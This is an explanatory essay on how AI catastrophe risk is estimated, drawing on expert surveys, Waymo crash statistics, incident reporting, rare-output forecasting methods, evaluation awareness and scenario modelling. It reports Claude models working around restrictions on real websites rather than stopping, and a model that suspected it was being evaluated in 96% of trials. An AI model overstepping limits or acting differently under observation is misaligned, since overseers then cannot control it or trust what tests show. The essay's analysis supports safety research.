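Survey estimates of AI risk depend on who answers as well as on the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk, and the median answer beforehand was between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

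Survey results can also depend on how the question is worded. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers suggested little concern about existential risk. Someone can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation today, so this doesn't contradict the 5% estimate. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. They could have many reasons besides extinction, so their preference doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

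The most publicised estimates come from individuals. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists estimates of 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these estimates are for extinction, and others are for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

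More discussion doesn't seem to make the estimates converge. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger over the next century worked together to find out why, and neither side moved much. But the sceptics put the chance of severe harm to humanity over the next 1,000 years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon AI will become dangerous, which evidence from the next few decades can help settle.

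Forecasts of smaller disasters can be tested sooner. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. They most often expected it to start with an AI error in critical infrastructure or with a cyberattack.

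## What can the record of AI systems themselves show?

Driverless cars have one of the clearest safety records of any AI system, because they repeat much the same task and people usually notice when they crash. Even so, showing that they rarely kill anyone takes a very long record. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how long it would have to be. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

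That distance is a minimum. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering it without a death, and cars ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, analysts would need about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show the cars to be safe before companies sold them to the public.

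### What Waymo's miles cover

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the RAND calculation. But the rate of 1.09 covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country, including motorcycles, while Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets in five cities. The company says it still has too few miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths. Anyone making that comparison later will also have to decide how to treat crashes that a Waymo did not cause. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him, causing him to strike a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's existing comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, both for its own cars and for human drivers.

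For less severe crashes, the evidence is strong. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where average human drivers would have had about 58. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

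Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven few miles on them. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a closed construction zone and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that nobody was hurt, but Waymo had already made changes after similar incidents in May. A long record on city streets could not have shown how often the cars would make these mistakes on freeways.

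A catastrophe that needs unusual conditions is harder still to rule out. Suppose a flaw in a fleet's shared software would make every car brake at once if a regional satellite signal failed. Only signal failures test for this danger, so if the signal has never failed, the fleet has had no exposure to it, however far it has driven. If the signal has failed twice without disaster, the 95% upper limit on the chance of disaster at the next failure is 78%. Similarly, a billion conversations with a chatbot provide little exposure to a takeover that would require abilities or access the chatbot doesn't have.

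### What AI incident records count

Incident records are a poor substitute for a measured rate, even for cars. US companies must report crashes involving automated vehicles to the federal government. Before using these reports, IIHS researchers had to delete hundreds of redundant records and discard others because, for example, the automation was off or no real crash had taken place. They judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes on public roads were serious enough for a person to have reported them to the police. Comparing all 736 with police records of human crashes would make the automated cars look more than four times as dangerous as a like-for-like count would.

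People who compile AI incidents also have to decide which harms to attribute to AI. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026) describes a crash in Phoenix in which an oncoming car hit a stationary Waymo and pushed it into another. An AI system was involved, but it probably didn't cause the crash. An analyst estimating how often AI causes harm would have to remove such cases. Collections that rely on news reports also miss any harm that no journalist hears about.

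Trends in these records can mislead even if every entry is accurate. Suppose the risk per use stays the same, but people use AI three times as much and report twice as large a share of the incidents. The recorded count will rise sixfold, while the true number of incidents will triple. That tripling matters to anyone paying for the damage, but it isn't evidence that the systems have become more dangerous.

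Waymo's growth shows how large this effect can be. Its cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in the four years IIHS studied and roughly 220 million in the following 18 months. At a constant crash rate, annual crashes would have risen more than tenfold. Raising the reporting threshold, by contrast, can lower the count without making anyone safer. Until 2025, scraping a car's underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash.

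The most important missing number is exposure, meaning how many chances a system had to fail. Self-driving car companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other company. For an AI agent, the equivalent of mileage might be the number of tasks it attempted, sorted by what it had permission to do. Ten unauthorised actions would be alarming in 1,000 tasks but would suggest a very low rate in a billion, provided that someone was checking the other tasks too.

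New laws may make the count more complete. According to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, California already requires large AI developers to report incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports could cover events inside companies that outsiders would never have discovered. The count will probably rise at first because companies have started reporting, as the count of aviation incidents did after the US regulator introduced computerised surveillance. Unless companies also report how much people use the systems, regulators will have the same difficulty that IIHS had with cars.

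Companies sometimes publish such incidents voluntarily. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal. The cases are good evidence that this behaviour can affect the outside world. To use them in precursor analysis, we would also need to know how many comparable tasks the models had attempted and the probability that such an action would lead to something much worse, which nobody has the records to estimate.

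### Forecasting outputs too rare to appear in tests

Language models answer so many questions that even very rare mistakes will happen. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test questions, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of dangerous answers at 0.3%. At that rate, a billion questions would produce 3 million dangerous answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to learn more from the same test.

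A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each question would produce a dangerous answer, rather than recording only whether one answer was dangerous. They then applied extreme value theory to the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

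Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will fall by the same proportion each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 questions would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60, and the riskiest of a million about 1 in 15. A test of 1,000 questions would probably have produced no dangerous answers, but the rise in the highest chance between 100 and 1,000 questions would have been a clear warning.

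To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated questions designed to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability of getting such instructions from a single question among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of just the riskiest.

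Some errors were very large, and the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of more than 3,000 on the same scale. The forecasts depend on only ten questions from each test, so an unlucky selection can make them much less accurate.

The method also assumes that future questions will come from the same distribution as the test questions. That assumption fails if someone discovers a new way to get around a model's safeguards and shares it online. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, because measuring the probability of any dangerous answer would have taken a lot of computation. Their figure therefore leaves out answers that give the same content in different words.

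Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) addressed this last problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed that testing each request once can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them on the first try, but when they collected 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

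Collecting so many answers is slow, so they used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then sampled from the altered model. To correct for the change, they weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times, and the altered version does so half the time. There is a 95% chance that 500 answers from the original will include no harmful ones. Of 500 answers from the altered version, about 250 will be harmful. The weights of these harmful answers average 1 in 5,000, so they add up to about 0.05. Dividing that by the 500 answers gives 1 in 10,000, the original rate.

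In the experiments, importance sampling generally agreed with brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. This check covers only outputs common enough for brute force to find, because Angell and colleagues excluded requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained nothing harmful. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is far too low to check with 10,000 samples.

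Small changes in wording also had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another AI model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one model's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to what users will see.

The researchers used estimates for 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were fairly accurate. But they divided the requests at random, so both groups almost certainly included versions of the same questions. Forecasting risks from entirely new questions would be a harder test.

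The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, and it relies on another AI to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model with bad goals might cause harm in ways the judge doesn't recognise. Their experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason at length, not agents carrying out long tasks.

### From a harmful output to a catastrophe

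Several more things must go wrong before a dangerous answer from an AI system leads to a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the first failure from the spread of its effects, the failure of safeguards, and the loss of any chance to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. If a model explains how to make a toxin, someone still has to want to use it, obtain the materials, make it work and avoid getting caught. Even an attack that killed millions could leave survivors able to rebuild.

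The chance of a takeover by an AI system depends heavily on whether its harmful actions are independent of one another. Suppose a catastrophe needs ten harmful actions in a row, and one action in 1,000 is harmful in tests. If the actions are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 1 in 10³⁰. But suppose one run in 1,000 begins with a harmful goal that makes every action in that run harmful. The chance of ten in a row is then close to 1 in 1,000. A test that looked at one action at a time would show the same share of harmful actions in both cases.

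Testers can distinguish these cases by following whole tasks and checking whether harmful actions tend to occur together. That would improve the estimate of the first step, but it wouldn't show how people or other safeguards would respond. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate the probability of the whole sequence.

### When the model or the setting changes

The record of one model may not apply to the next. Waymo's comparison pools the miles from all its software releases. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that it is hard to draw definite conclusions from the total because the software keeps changing. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the record and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics.

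Both points are reasonable. Suppose Waymo had divided its 271 million miles equally among ten releases, and one release had no serious crashes. Based on its 27 million miles, the upper limit on that release's rate would be about 0.11 serious crashes per million miles, roughly half the human rate. That would still be good evidence that the release was safer than human drivers, but much weaker than the pooled record's 95% reduction. For rarer events, such as deaths, one release's miles would show almost nothing.

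Pooling is harder to justify for language models because a new model may be able to do things that its predecessor couldn't. The earlier model's safe record may therefore reflect a lack of ability instead of good behaviour. A model that can't break into a computer network will never do so, however often it is tested. If its successor can, the earlier tests provide no exposure to the new danger. Developers could carry over some of the evidence if they knew which causes of safe behaviour had stayed the same, but they would need to explain the behaviour as well as count more safe tests.

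A model's behaviour may also depend on whether it appears to be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The tests therefore contained few examples of what the model does when it doesn't suspect this, though the finding doesn't show that the suspicion made it behave better.

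Suppose testers run 3,000 trials and see no harmful behaviour. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of such behaviour. If the model suspected a test in 96% of the trials, only 120 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. On the most pessimistic assumption, the other 2,880 are uninformative and the limit rises to 2.5%. Running more tests of the same kind would help very little, because 96% of the new trials would have the same flaw.

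Trials in which the model voiced no suspicion of being tested would deserve more weight if it behaved the same way when it did voice suspicion. But a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers can make the trials more realistic or study real use, where they have less control and may miss harm. Importance sampling can accurately estimate how often a model misbehaves in a test, but this doesn't show how often it misbehaves elsewhere.

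### Estimates without any losses

Some researchers therefore start with the ways a catastrophe might happen. *Dark Speculation* divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. One group would write detailed scenarios. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each one was and how much damage it would do, and decision-makers would combine the results. Repeating the process would move more catastrophes from the unimagined category to the imagined one.

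Insurers already do part of this for terrorism by estimating their losses from imaginary attacks. In 2024 the US government asked them what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. It told them to assume that the attack had happened, so the exercise shows that insurers can estimate the cost of an unprecedented event, but not that they can estimate its probability.

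Adding up probabilities from scenarios can also go wrong. Suppose underwriters give three separate scenarios yearly rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000, for a total of 0.13% a year. If they think of ten more scenarios at 1 in 10,000 each, the total rises to 0.23%, even though the danger hasn't changed. Any overlap between scenarios would also inflate the total.

A vivid story can make a bomb on one particular street corner seem more likely than a bomb somewhere in Atlanta, although it is much less likely. Underwriters need to estimate the chance of the whole class of attacks that the story represents, so they again have to choose a reference class. *Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the writers and underwriters independent. This may stop writers from overrating their own stories, but the underwriters still have no past losses to check their estimates against.

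*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, compares a scenario-based method with one that uses Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. It can include connections between steps that an analyst would miss by multiplying the average probability of each step.

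Suppose a cyberattack has to break into a network and then spread, and there is a 20% chance that AI systems have become highly capable at hacking. If they have, the first step succeeds 50% of the time and the second 40%. If they haven't, the figures are 5% and 2%. The overall chance that both steps succeed is 4.1%. Multiplying their average success rates, 14% and 9.6%, gives only 1.3%, because it ignores that the steps tend to succeed together when both depend on the same ability.

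New evidence, such as a test result, can also change the network's estimate of harm before any harm has happened. Suppose a hacking test gives a positive result for 90% of highly capable systems and 10% of others. A positive result would raise the probability that a system is highly capable from 20% to 69%, and the chance of a successful attack from 4.1% to about 14%.

However, someone still has to choose the structure of such a network and estimate most of its numbers. The workshop paper notes that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated figures, and that the calculations become difficult as the networks grow. Missing pathways, already a problem for fault trees, are even harder to find for AI that people use for almost anything. One framework the paper describes gives ranges of risk and records the assumptions behind them, instead of calculating a single probability.

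Better tests can narrow the estimates of some inputs, such as how often a model gives dangerous help under known conditions. Analysts still have to judge whether behaviour in tests will carry over to real use, how many people would try to misuse the model, whether governments and other safeguards would respond in time, and whether society could recover. They also have to judge how much probability to leave for catastrophes that nobody has imagined.

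Errors in these judgements can matter more than the precision of the measurements. Suppose an attack requires dangerous help from a model, someone able to use it, and a failure of the defences. If the estimated probabilities of the last two could each be ten times too high or ten times too low, their product could vary by a factor of 10,000, even if the first probability were measured perfectly.

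Exercises with people can provide some evidence about the later steps. *Dark Speculation* describes a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams playing attackers planned a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. The result applies to the models those teams used, so researchers would have to repeat the exercise as models improve.
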